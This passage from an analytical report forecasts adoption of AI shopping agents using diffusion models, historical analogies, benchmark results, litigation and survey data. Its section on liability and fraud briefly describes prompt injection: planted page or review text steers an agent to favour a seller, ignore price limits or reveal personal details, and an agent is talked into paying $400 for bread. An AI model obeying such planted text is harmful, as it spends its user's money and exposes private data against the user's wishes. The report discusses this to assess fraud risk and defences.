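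Advertisers kept automated buying but restricted where their programs could buy. EMARKETER expected spending in private marketplaces to grow nearly 13% in 2025, against about 3% in open exchanges, citing the quality of the ad space as one reason. In ANA's latest benchmark, the more successful advertisers bought from about 19,000 fewer sites and apps than the others and turned 52.3% of their spending into qualifying ads, compared with 31.1% for the others. The same could happen with shopping agents if people who have a bad experience limit their agent to approved shops instead of abandoning it.

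### What AI agents add

Language models are entering ad buying at the planning stage, where people find publishers, negotiate packages and set up campaigns. Two competing standards cover much of this work. The IAB Tech Lab's Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) extend OpenRTB, the message format that most ad auctions already use. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) lets a buyer specify what it wants done and leaves the method to the platform. An agent can use either one to search for ad space, negotiate and prepare a deal.

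Hardly any money moves through ad tech's two AI agent protocols yet, Jochen Schlosser, technology chief at the advertising software company Adform, said in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Adform serves both buyers and sellers, so it is well placed to see such deals, though it also has to pay for supporting the standards. Schlosser said that buyers "don't crave for autonomy they crave for assistance". In April, IAB also described ad buying by agents as being in its "early days".

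Platforms' controls fit this description. X gave AI agents 23 tools for running ad campaigns, ten of which can change live accounts, but every campaign an agent creates stays paused until a person activates it (Rijo, 2026, *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*). These campaigns therefore don't add to the narrow count.

More automated bidding hasn't removed much human work either. *Marketers still spend 10 hours a week on manual optimization, DV finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,020 marketers in 25 countries. The share using AI bidding tools from outside companies rose from 42% to 50% in a year, but the time they spent adjusting campaigns by hand fell by only 14 minutes, to just under ten hours a week.

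Large language models are also poorly suited to bidding in the auctions. If one call to a model cost a tenth of a cent and a bidder considered a hundred requests for each ad it won, it would spend ten cents on model calls to buy an ad worth less than one cent. General agents are more likely to set up campaigns and leave the bidding to specialised programs. A $70,000 campaign at $7 per thousand ads buys 10 million ads, but an AI agent that planned it would add only one or a few deals to the narrow count.

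### Which markets are similar

Central exchanges made advertising unusually easy to automate. Three buying platforms and three selling platforms began testing the OpenRTB bidding protocol in November 2010, and IAB adopted it as a standard in January 2012. A company that connected to one exchange could then deal with thousands of publishers. Shopping agents have no equivalent exchange, and most of their orders still go through individual shops' web pages.

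Each decision also involves very little money. As with x402 payments, a person's approval would cost several times as much as the purchase. An advertiser makes millions of purchases and can judge the average result, so it can tolerate many bad ones, whereas a household that buys one washing machine can't average out a mistake. Ad space becomes worthless once the page has loaded, so a seller can't wait for a person to decide.

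Budgets set by people are easier to copy, because a household can cap its agent's spending just as a company caps the cost of a campaign. A budget limits the total loss, but ANA's figures show that money within the budget can still be wasted.

Yang and colleagues propose an exchange modelled on ad auctions, in which groups of AI agents would bid to carry out a person's task, such as arranging a business trip to Beijing for under $3,000. These bids would be much harder to compare than bids for an ad, because they would differ in flights, hotels and the chance of failure. They also acknowledge that one round of bidding would not be enough to coordinate agents that have to work together.

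The closest match to programmatic advertising is the purchase of data and computing in small amounts, where an agent can check the result quickly and a mistake costs cents. In a reasonable fast scenario, transactions between agents would reach half of spending in these markets five years after the first large volumes, provided that a common exchange or standard emerges. Like advertising, spot freight has competitive bidding and capacity that is lost if unsold, but each load costs far more than an ad, so automation there will probably take longer. Advertising is a poor guide to how quickly ordinary shopping or hiring will change.

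## Fitting adoption curves to early data

AI agents' orders were about 0.05% of Stripe's payments in late November 2026. If the ratio of agents' orders to everyone else's grows tenfold a year, agents will reach 5% in about two years. If it only doubles each year, they will take almost seven. One or two years of data aren't enough to tell which rate is right, so a forecaster has to rely heavily on how older technologies spread, and most of those were tools that left the decision to a person.

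### Two models of adoption

The logistic curve describes a share that rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling:

*p*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *p*(*t*) is the share at time *t*, measured in years, and *K* is the ceiling. The growth rate *r* sets how steep the curve is, *t*₀ is the date at which the share reaches half of *K*, and e is about 2.718. If the ceiling is 100%, the formula becomes a straight line:

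ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀).

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. A share of 20%, for example, has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds rise by *r* every year, so *r* is the log-odds growth. It is 0.69 if the odds double each year and 2.30 if they grow tenfold.

The log-odds are −7.60 at a share of 0.05% and −2.94 at 5%, a difference of 4.66. Growing from 0.05% to 5% would therefore take 2.0 years if the log-odds rise by 2.30 per year, or 6.7 years if they rise by 0.69 per year.

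Frank Bass published the other common model in 1969 to predict sales of household durables. It separates people who adopt a product on their own from people who copy others:

d*F*/d*t* = (*a* + *c* · *F*)(1 − *F*).

*F* is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and d*F*/d*t* is how much that fraction grows per year. The coefficient of innovation, *a*, is the rate at which people adopt without anyone's example, and the coefficient of imitation, *c*, measures how strongly existing adopters influence the rest. (Textbooks usually write *p* and *q* for *a* and *c*.) Multiplying *F* by the ceiling, *M*, which is the eventual number of adopters, gives the number so far. Suppose *a* is 1% and *c* is 40%. At the start, people adopt at a rate of 1% of the eventual total per year. When half have adopted, the other half adopt at a rate of 1% + 40% × 50% = 21% a year, which is 10.5%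 of the eventual total. If *a* is zero, the Bass curve is a logistic curve with growth rate *c*.

The Bass model counts first-time adopters, including someone who lets an agent buy one pair of shoes and never does so again. It is therefore better for forecasting how many people will try an agent than what share of purchases agents will make.

A forecaster should fit the buyer-side and seller-side shares separately and multiply the results, rather than fit either curve directly to the share of deals with programs on both sides. If the buyer-side share doubles in a year, the seller-side share triples and the matching ratio stays the same, the joint share grows sixfold. Once nearly all sellers use programs, the joint share can grow only about as fast as the buyer-side share.

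### What early data leave open

Small errors in measuring a tiny share become large errors in the growth rate. Suppose a forecaster measures a tenfold rise over one year, but the starting and ending measurements could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true rise could be anywhere from 2.5-fold to 40-fold, so the share could take between 1.3 and 5.1 years to grow from 0.05% to 5%.

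The ceiling is even harder to estimate. The two logistic curves below start at the same share and have the same growth rate of 2.30, but one levels off at 100% and the other at 5%.

| Years from the start | Share if the ceiling is 100% | Share if the ceiling is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.46% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 83% | 5.0% |

After a year the curves differ by 0.04 percentage points, far less than payment companies' estimates of today's share differ from each other. The data won't show which curve fits better until it is too late for the forecast to be much use.

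Letting software estimate the ceiling doesn't solve this. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) found that when the Bass model and similar models are fitted with an unknown ceiling, the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last observation, as if growth were about to stop. The estimated imitation coefficient tends to fall as researchers add later data, and also as the estimated ceiling rises. These patterns have no simple correction, because *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that they can reverse, depending on how skewed the adoption curve is.

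It is safer to base the adoption curve's ceiling on which purchases people might ever hand over to AI agents than on the early data, and to run the forecast with several possible ceilings.

### Extrapolating the autumn of 2026

Agent orders on Forter's network rose about sixteenfold in the roughly 90 days to late November. If agents' share of purchases started at 0.05% and its odds kept growing sixteenfold every 90 days, the log-odds would rise by 2.77 each period. Reaching 10% requires a rise of 5.40, which would take 1.95 periods, or 175 days. Agents would pass 10% of all purchases in late May 2027 and half in early August.

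A forecaster should reject this result, even though the arithmetic is right. Sixteenfold growth every 90 days is about 76,000-fold growth a year, but Forter reported 197-fold growth for the year. Orders therefore grew much more slowly for most of the year than in the autumn, increasing only about twelvefold between the 2025 peak season and September 2026.

The autumn's growth also had causes that won't repeat every 90 days. Without Muse, the rise was about 7.5-fold, and holiday shopping and better detection of agents probably account for part of that. The holiday effect can be large. ClickZ's *Online Sales Account for 1 Percent of Retail Sales* reports that US online sales rose 36% in the last quarter of 2000, according to the first official figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* puts the rise at 4% after seasonal adjustment and later revisions. Assuming all orders on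 Forter's network doubled between early September and Cyber Week, the agents' share without Muse rose 3.75-fold, and reaching 10% would take a year instead of six months.

Forecasters can also check how many shoppers a forecast requires. Americans spent about $340 billion online in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), so a 10% share would be $34 billion a quarter. If each agent user makes one $200 purchase every six weeks, that takes about 78 million users. Only about 2.5 million people shopped with Muse in its first six weeks. A popular assistant might gain 78 million users in six months, but those users would also have to buy through it regularly.

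### Online retail, contactless cards and voice shopping

Early growth misled forecasters about online shopping in the same way. US online sales more than doubled in 1999, according to ClickZ. They rose 72% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2000, which took their share of retail from 0.6% to 1.0%, but only 18% in the following year. A logistic curve through those two shares, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 10% in 2005. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* puts the share at 2.5% in the third quarter of that year. The share didn't reach 10% until early 2019.

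The pandemic then pushed the online share of US retail sales from 11.9% to 16.3% in a single quarter. The share fell to 14.2% by spring 2022 and did not return to 16.3% until spring 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly 18%, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). At the average pace since early 2019, online sales would reach half of US retail sales in the mid-2040s.

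Contactless payment, in which a customer taps a card or phone on the terminal, took much less time to spread once adoption was under way. Taps were under 1% of Visa's US transactions early in its campaign to promote them (Digital Transactions, *Visa Gets Set for the Next Big EMV Phase*). They reached nearly 10% of in-store payments by the end of 2020 (NFC Times) and nearly 20% about a year later (NFCW, *One in five in-person Visa card transactions in the US are now contactless*). The share was above 50% by July 2024 (PYMNTS, *Visa*) and nearly 70% by January 2026 (Visa, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). From 2022 the odds grew at a fairly steady rate of about 75% a year, so a logistic curve fits this period well.

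In Britain, contactless rose from 3% of all payments to 39% in a decade, but the number of contactless payments grew only 2% in 2025, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK mobile wallet adoption reaches 65% as digital payments mature*. The total includes payments that nobody could make by tapping, such as online purchases with a typed card number. The ceiling of an adoption curve therefore depends on which transactions are counted in the total, and agents will level off at a lower share of all consumer spending than of online retail.

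Voice shopping is the closest of these cases to an AI agent, since the customer tells a program what to buy. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast that voice shopping would grow from $2 billion to $40 billion by 2022, according to Retail Dive. RetailDetail put US sales through smart speakers at $2.1 billion in 2018, less than half a percent of online sales. The forecast did not look extreme, because $40 billion would have been only about 4% of US online sales in 2022. Reaching that share implied that the odds of an online purchase being made by voice would grow about 1.8-fold a year, slower than the doubling in the slow case for agents.

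Amazon won't say how much people buy through its Echo speakers, so the $40 billion can't be checked against an exact total, but the evidence suggests that the forecast was far too high. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said that voice orders brought in no meaningful revenue, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*. Amazon replied that more than half of Echo owners had used it to shop. Both statements can be true if most of those owners did so only once or twice. Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) cites a report, which Amazon disputed, that 90% of people who tried to buy through Alexa did not try again.

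eMarketer's *Purchases Via Smart Speakers Are Not Taking Off* still expected 10.8% of US online buyers to make a purchase by smart speaker in 2020. It blamed slow growth on worries about payment security and privacy, and on the lack of a screen, which limited most purchases to reorders and things that buyers didn't need to see. Muse and similar agents can show the buyer a product, so they avoid the last problem. They don't avoid the gap between trying a new way to shop and spending much money through it.

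### How fast people and firms took up AI

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals in a US survey said they used generative AI for work by November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. If the share was 1% at the release, the odds of use grew about fourfold a year, and faster if the share was lower. None of the shopping and payment cases comes close to that rate.

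Firms adopted AI more slowly. In the Census Bureau's business survey, the share using AI rose from 3.7% in the autumn of 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use it within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). The odds that a firm used AI therefore grew about 1.7-fold a year.

In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed its survey question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions". From then until May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Joining the two series makes adoption appear to nearly double within months, mostly because the question changed. By August 2026, use ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of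 the largest, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*.

The measured adoption rate also depends on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

### Using a tool and handing it a decision

The table compares how long each technology took. The times for AI are rougher than the others because they are based on the assumption that the odds grew at the steady rates calculated above.

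| What the share measures | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 10% to 50% | Did a program take over the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sales in US retail | 18.5 | Not reached after 7.5; about 25 at the recent pace | No |
| Contactless in Visa's US in-store payments | Unknown | 3.5 | No |
| Contactless in all UK payments | Unknown | Not reached by 2025 | No |
| Voice orders in US online sales | Apparently never reached 1% | – | No |
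| US individuals using generative AI for work | About 1.7 or less | About 1.6 | Not measured |
| US firms using AI | About 4.4 | About 4 | Not measured |

The AI surveys count any use of AI, so they don't measure delegation. The best-measured cases of delegation are among professionals. For example, the share of euro-dollar trading volume with a trading program on at least one side rose from 5% to 50% in three years. There are almost no comparable cases for consumers.

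A forecast can allow for this by treating use and delegation separately. If people approve 71% of agent orders, as they may now, agents have to place about 17% of all orders before 5% go through without approval. Going from 0.05% to 17% takes 2.6 years if the odds grow tenfold a year and 8.7 years if they double, compared with 2.0 and 6.7 years to reach 5%. The delay shrinks if buyers drop the approval step as they gain experience, and grows if assistants require approval.

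### The missing failures

Tables like this one overstate how often new technologies succeed, because there is rarely a data series for a product that fails at 0.2% adoption. Voice shopping is included only because it was famous enough for people to write about its failure.

Even a successful technology can have an earlier failed attempt behind it. Digital Transactions notes that the card brands had already tried contactless payment in the mid-2000s, before Visa's later promotion of it. Contactless took about 15 years from that first attempt to reach 10% of Visa's in-store payments in the US. A forecaster who counts from the second launch will get a much shorter time, and nobody knows in advance whether the current shopping agents are a first attempt or a second.

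Leaving out unfinished cases causes a similar error. US contactless is the only row with a measured time from 10% to 50%, so an average of completed cases would be 3.5 years. Online retail has already spent 7.5 years above 10% without getting halfway to 50%, and it should count as taking at least that long.

The forecast also has to include the chance of failure. Suppose 40% of new ways to shop that reach 0.05% eventually reach 5%, and half of those do so within four years (both figures are invented). The chance that a new one reaches 5% within four years is then 20%, but a forecaster who looked only at those that reached 5% would estimate 50%.

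### Does AI's own progress make these curves too slow?

One can reasonably argue that past cases underestimate how quickly AI agents will spread. An Echo speaker without a screen could never show its owner a pair of shoes, but an agent can improve greatly between orders without the buyer purchasing anything new. Better models lower the expected loss from a bad choice. They can also remove the need for others to adapt. Contactless payment required terminals and new cards, whereas Muse can buy from ordinary shop pages. The rapid spread of generative AI among workers also supports this argument.

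One counterargument is that habits, contracts and law determine how fast people adopt a technology, however good it is. Contactless payment is a fairly clean test because the technology was the same everywhere, so its quality can't explain differences in adoption between countries. According to NFC Times, taps made up nearly two-thirds of Visa's face-to-face transactions outside the United States at the end of 2020, but nearly 10% inside it.

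Online retail offers a test of whether adoption speeds up as technology improves. Internet connections, phones and delivery all improved enormously after 2000. Yet the odds that a retail sale was made online grew about 17% a year between 2000 and 2010 and only about 11% a year between 2010 and 2019, when most Americans acquired a smartphone. Better technology may have kept growth from slowing further, but it didn't speed it up.

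The difference between workers and firms also supports the reply, though less strongly. Both had access to the same models, but the odds of use grew about fourfold a year for workers and 1.7-fold for firms. Part of that gap comes from the surveys, since workers report their own use, while a manager answering for a firm may not know what the staff are using. Firms also have to settle questions about data, contracts and liability that an employee using a chatbot can ignore.

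Progress in AI is therefore a good reason to expect people to try agents quickly, but a weaker reason to expect them to stop approving purchases. If agents catch on at all, a reasonable central range is that the odds of an order being placed by an agent grow between 1.7-fold and fourfold a year. At those rates, the share of orders placed by agents would rise from 0.05% to 5% in roughly three to nine years. Tenfold annual growth is possible but unlikely, because the same rise would take two years at a pace that none of the measured cases sustained.

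## Judging what speeds or blocks delegation

How fast agents' share of orders grows depends on whether they buy the right things, whether shops allow them, who pays for their mistakes, and whether people want to delegate purchases. Competence will probably matter least to whether the share is high or low in 2030, despite getting the most attention, because models are likely to improve either way. It is much less certain that people will stop approving each purchase.

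### Competence

In November, Visa (2026) released a test in which 22 AI models from 12 labs each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times, for 990 runs. In one task, a customer wants a TV and mentions a brand a relative recommended. She doesn't mention her budget, the video formats the TV must support or her interest in gaming, so the model has to ask about them. A run passes only if the model uncovers every requirement and then makes the right decision, which may be to buy nothing.

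Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that the models failed 42.8% of runs. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%, and Gemini and Muse agents scored highest. Of the failed runs, 54% ended in a purchase, so in about 23% of all runs the model bought something unsuitable or bought without knowing enough to justify the choice.

Models passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time. If every attempt had had the same 57.2% chance of passing, that figure would have been only 19%, so the failures must be concentrated in particular models and tasks. A company could therefore make its agent more reliable by letting it buy on its own only in categories where it rarely fails.

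The test probably understates how well a good agent handles ordinary shopping. The five models that were most expensive to run passed 67.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest. Ordinary purchases, such as reordering printer ink, also involve few hidden requirements. But the test stops before checkout, where agents can make further mistakes. A buyer deciding whether to delegate also needs to compare the agent with herself, and Visa lets people take the test but hasn't announced how often they pass.

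Older experiments found subtler problems. In Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents requested offers from businesses' agents and tended to accept the first one they received, which rewarded fast replies more than better offers. Allouah and co-authors (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had agents shop in a mock online store and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. The agents favoured certain positions on the page, avoided products marked as sponsored and preferred those the platform endorsed. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may have weaker or different biases.

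Biases like these affect which seller makes the sale, but they may not slow delegation much, because buyers rarely see the offers their agent passed over. In Anthropic's staff market, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices and didn't notice. Buyers would much more easily notice a mistake such as a TV that doesn't work with their games console.

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market in which 25 agents hire one another for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. One agent posts a task, others submit sealed bids, and the winner does the work. The first agent then inspects the result, without seeing its true score, and pays between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

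The agents completed useful work and formed lasting trading relationships, but disputes over payment persisted. This is evidence that agents can trade services with little human help, but it is almost no evidence of how often they would choose to. Liu and colleagues barred agents from doing their own tasks and set rewards at five times a baseline model's cost, with more for harder tasks. If that cost is 2 cents and the baseline succeeds 80% of the time, a batch of ten pays 10 × 5 × $0.02 / 0.8 = $1.25 for work that costs the baseline about 20 cents. Real trade would have to compete with agents doing the job themselves. The agents also ran on small, cheap models such as GPT 5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, well behind the best available in late 2026.

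Visa has run its test only once, so the results don't yet show a trend. The most useful figure to follow is how often a model passes all three attempts at a task, because people are unlikely to stop checking an agent that sometimes fails a task it has done correctly before.

### Access

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity refused to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

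On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. The law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, because only the user's own browser contacts Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of that browser to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions on where to click. Perplexity compared this to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, but the court didn't rule on the comparison, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Comet (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026). The case continues in the lower court.

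The ruling is too narrow for a forecaster to treat as a general right of entry for agents. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." An agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts the shop directly might lose. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite hiQ Labs, which copied public LinkedIn profiles, to show how much this can matter. hiQ won a ruling under the same anti-hacking law in 2022, but later that year it accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction, after a lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

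Shops can also block an agent without going to court. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*. Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands didn't let AI assistants complete a purchase, 凤凰网 reports. eBay, United Airlines and the department store chain Kohl's are among the companies that restrict agents.

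Both sides have commercial reasons as well as principles. Amazon sells advertising on its pages, and advertisers gain little from showing ads to an agent. Amazon argued in court that it has to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Meta hopes to earn fees on Muse's purchases, so it benefits from reaching as many shops as possible.

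A shop that most buyers already visit has less to gain from outside agents than one that depends on being found. Walmart has still opened a gateway to Muse, though such gateways may come with limits. In a survey of 1,185 merchants for PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), merchants welcomed AI that personalises loyalty offers and places orders by rule, but resisted letting it control prices or switch customers to competitors. But switching to a cheaper shop is one of the main things a buyer would want her agent to do.

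Existing blocks should have little effect on growth from today's level, because today's share already reflects them. New blocks would matter more. If shops that account for half of agents' current sales blocked them, and the buyers didn't use agents elsewhere, agents' share would halve. Older technologies suggest that the odds corresponding to this share would grow 1.7-fold to fourfold a year, so recovery would take 6 to 16 months. Blocks also limit how high the share can go, but a limit of 50% would have little effect on a forecast of 5%.

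Courts are making it harder to keep agents out by law, but large shops are blocking them by other means. The most informative change would be Amazon reaching a deal with an outside agent, because it would show that a shop with its own assistant and a large advertising business can still profit from letting outside agents in.

### Liability and fraud

Major US banks have told customers that they are responsible if an AI agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it, according to Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. JPMorgan Chase bans outside agents from acting for its customers, 凤凰网 reports. Banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts by October, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. California is examining whether the banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes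 Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

Shops don't necessarily cover mistakes made by a customer's agent. Best Buy disclaims responsibility for a digital agent's errors in its terms. But American Express plans to protect customers against mistaken charges on eligible purchases by registered agents. Registration gives the card company some control over which agents it covers, but the protection won't help customers who use unregistered agents.

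Consumer law protects buyers more against fraud than against an agent's bad choices. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised credit card charges, but a buyer who gave an agent her card and told it to shop may struggle to show that its purchase was unauthorised. If courts treated agents as tools in payment disputes too, she would probably be responsible for the mistake. In Britain and the European Union, buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days for any reason, so it matters less who made the mistake. However, this right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings, and travel orders are among the largest that agents place.

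Return terms can matter more than which model chooses the product. Suppose an agent saves a laptop buyer an hour worth $20 and costs $2 to use, for a gain of $18 before mistakes. Suppose also that she would never choose the wrong laptop herself, and that a wrong one costs her $20 in time if she can return it free, or $200 if she has to resell it.

| Chance of a wrong purchase | Expected loss with free returns | Expected loss without returns |
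|---|---|---|
| 23%, roughly the average in Visa's test | $4.60 | $46 |
| 10%, roughly the best models if they bought after failing as often as the rest | $2 | $20 |

With free returns, delegating pays with either model. Without them, it pays with neither.

Agents face a kind of fraud that human shoppers don't. An agent may mistake text planted on a page for an instruction from its owner. The text can be invisible to people or buried in a product review, and it might tell the agent to prefer one seller, ignore a price limit or hand over personal details. *Magentic Marketplace* included dishonest businesses that tried such tricks, and some models, but not all, sent them payments. Sellers may not need hidden text. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* describes a viral video in which someone talked an agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread.

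The most dependable defences don't rely on the model's judgement. If the buyer has signed a mandate with a $10 limit for groceries, the payment company can refuse a $400 loaf even if the agent has agreed to buy it. But the company can't tell whether a $9 loaf is stale, or whether planted text made the agent choose it. One page could also mislead every copy of the same agent that visits, so losses may come in clusters, which makes them harder to insure than individual shoppers' separate mistakes.

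Mastercard reports that 78% of financial institutions expect agents to increase fraud significantly. The figure comes from Accenture, a consultancy that advises banks on such problems. For now, the rules are mostly getting stricter for people who use agents. A forecaster should raise her estimate if a large card network promises to refund agents' mistakes as well as fraud, or if California makes banks drop their exclusions. She should lower it, at least for a few years, after a large theft through a popular agent.

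### Willingness

People are much more willing to let an agent look for products than to let it pay. The table combines three surveys. PYMNTS Intelligence asked 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Visa surveyed Americans, and *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives the figure for AI shopping. The last row is from an Accenture survey of 26,000 people that Mastercard cites.

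| What people said | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI for at least one shopping task | United States | 54% |
| Trust AI to handle payments for them | United States | 23% |
| Would let an agent search and compare products | Three countries | 56% |
| Would let an agent start a purchase, then approve it | Three countries | 44% |
| Would give an agent access to saved payment details | Three countries | 35% |
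| Would give an agent full autonomy | Three countries | 6% |
| Are open to an agent buying independently within limits | 16 countries | 9% |

Visa and Mastercard both sell services meant to make agents' payments trustworthy, and a Visa company commissioned the PYMNTS Intelligence survey. The sponsors therefore have a reason to describe reluctance as a lack of trust, which they can help fix, rather than a lack of interest, though this doesn't make the figures wrong. In the same survey, 26% of consumers said that no safeguard would make them comfortable with an autonomous agent. The share was 31% in the United States but only 12% in Brazil and 9% in the United Arab Emirates, so the American figure probably doesn't reflect a fixed human trait.

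People delegate far less than even the lowest survey answers suggest. About 0.03% of online spending in late 2026 may have gone through agents without a person's approval, a share 200 times smaller than the 6% of people who say they would grant full autonomy. Willing people may delegate only a few purchases, as happened with voice shopping. Many of them also haven't had a convenient way to delegate, because the most popular agent has existed only since September and checks with its user before it buys.

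Some published figures on behaviour are older than they look. The widely repeated estimate that agents make 0.4% of online purchases already appears in Mastercard's May 2026 report, whose source list points to adoption benchmarks from Presenc AI. The estimate therefore predates Muse and can't show how people responded to it.

People who have tried agents may be keener on them. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said that users "seem to be coming back", but Stripe earns money from their purchases and published no figure for repeat use. A repeat rate would be very useful to forecasters, because the lack of one should have been an early warning about voice shopping.

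Another objection is that people like shopping and won't give it up however well agents perform. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director whom Landymore quotes, said that shopping is "not really a problem to be solved". For someone who enjoys choosing shoes, doing it herself is a benefit, so she has no reason to delegate the purchase even to a free and perfect agent.

Mastercard replies that delegation will depend on the type of purchase. It expects people to hand over insurance renewals, utility switching, subscriptions and regular grocery shopping first, and to keep choosing luxuries and things that express who they are. The popularity of Amazon's Subscribe & Save fits this prediction, since many people are evidently happy to have products like detergent reordered automatically. But they chose the detergent themselves, and a repeating order doesn't require trust in an agent's judgement.

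The survey evidence for the reply is weaker than one might expect. When PYMNTS Intelligence asked when people would let an agent order automatically, the most common answer, at 22%, was when they had a day to cancel. A price falling below a limit they had set and a hard-to-find item becoming available each drew 20%, while 17% chose a routine purchase they had made before and 16% chose a frequently bought product running low. People seem to want an agent for catching bargains and scarce goods at least as much as for dull errands, which is consistent with agents' early orders being large. The preference for a day to cancel also suggests that being able to undo a purchase matters more than how boring the purchase is.

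People's enjoyment of shopping probably limits how much they will eventually delegate without doing much to slow early growth. If people enjoyed shopping enough to handle half of their online spending themselves, agents' share of the total could still grow a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, which is only a fifth of the remaining half. A better test would compare agents' share of spending on detergent with their share of spending on clothes, but the average order values by category that Forter has published don't show those shares.

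### Which conditions matter most by 2030

The ranking below covers consumer purchases that an agent makes without approval, with ordinary shop checkouts counting as programs. The last column estimates how many times larger the agents' share would be in 2030 if the condition in that row turned out well instead of badly, with the others unchanged. These estimates are judgements, and they shouldn't be multiplied together, because better liability rules would also make people more willing to delegate.

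| Rank | Condition | Change that should raise the forecast most | Effect on the 2030 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willingness | A popular assistant lets people set a budget, and most regular users do | About 5 times |
| 2 | Liability and fraud | Card networks refund agents' mistakes by default | About 3 times |
| 3 | Access | Amazon admits outside agents | About 2 times |
| 4 | Competence | Leading models pass nearly every repeated attempt at everyday tasks | About 1.5 times |

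Willingness comes first partly because it can raise the share of orders placed without approval even if agents place no more orders. People may now approve 71% of agent orders. If agents no longer needed approval for any of them, the share without approval would rise 3.4-fold, and more people using agents would raise it further. This change could also happen quickly, because an assistant's maker can offer budgets to millions of users in one update.

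Liability ranks above access because a bank's rule applies to its customers at every shop, whereas a shop's block applies only to that shop. Liability rules could also change more by 2030, since regulators and card companies have only begun to decide who should pay. Competence ranks last because the best models will probably handle most everyday purchases well by then in nearly any plausible future, so it does little to help predict which outcome will occur. If agents remained unreliable, competence would rank first, since neither shoppers nor banks would have much reason to trust them.

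Willingness to delegate matters less in procurement, because companies have long let software place orders within limits. Liability and suppliers' readiness to deal with buyers' agents probably matter most there.

The order also changes if a purchase counts only when the shop has its own AI agent. Access then comes first, and the kind of access matters more than the amount, because purchases through ordinary checkouts or simple gateways don't count. Merchants' reluctance to let AI control prices is therefore a stronger reason to expect a low share on this narrow count than anything consumers say in surveys.

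## Weighing published forecasts

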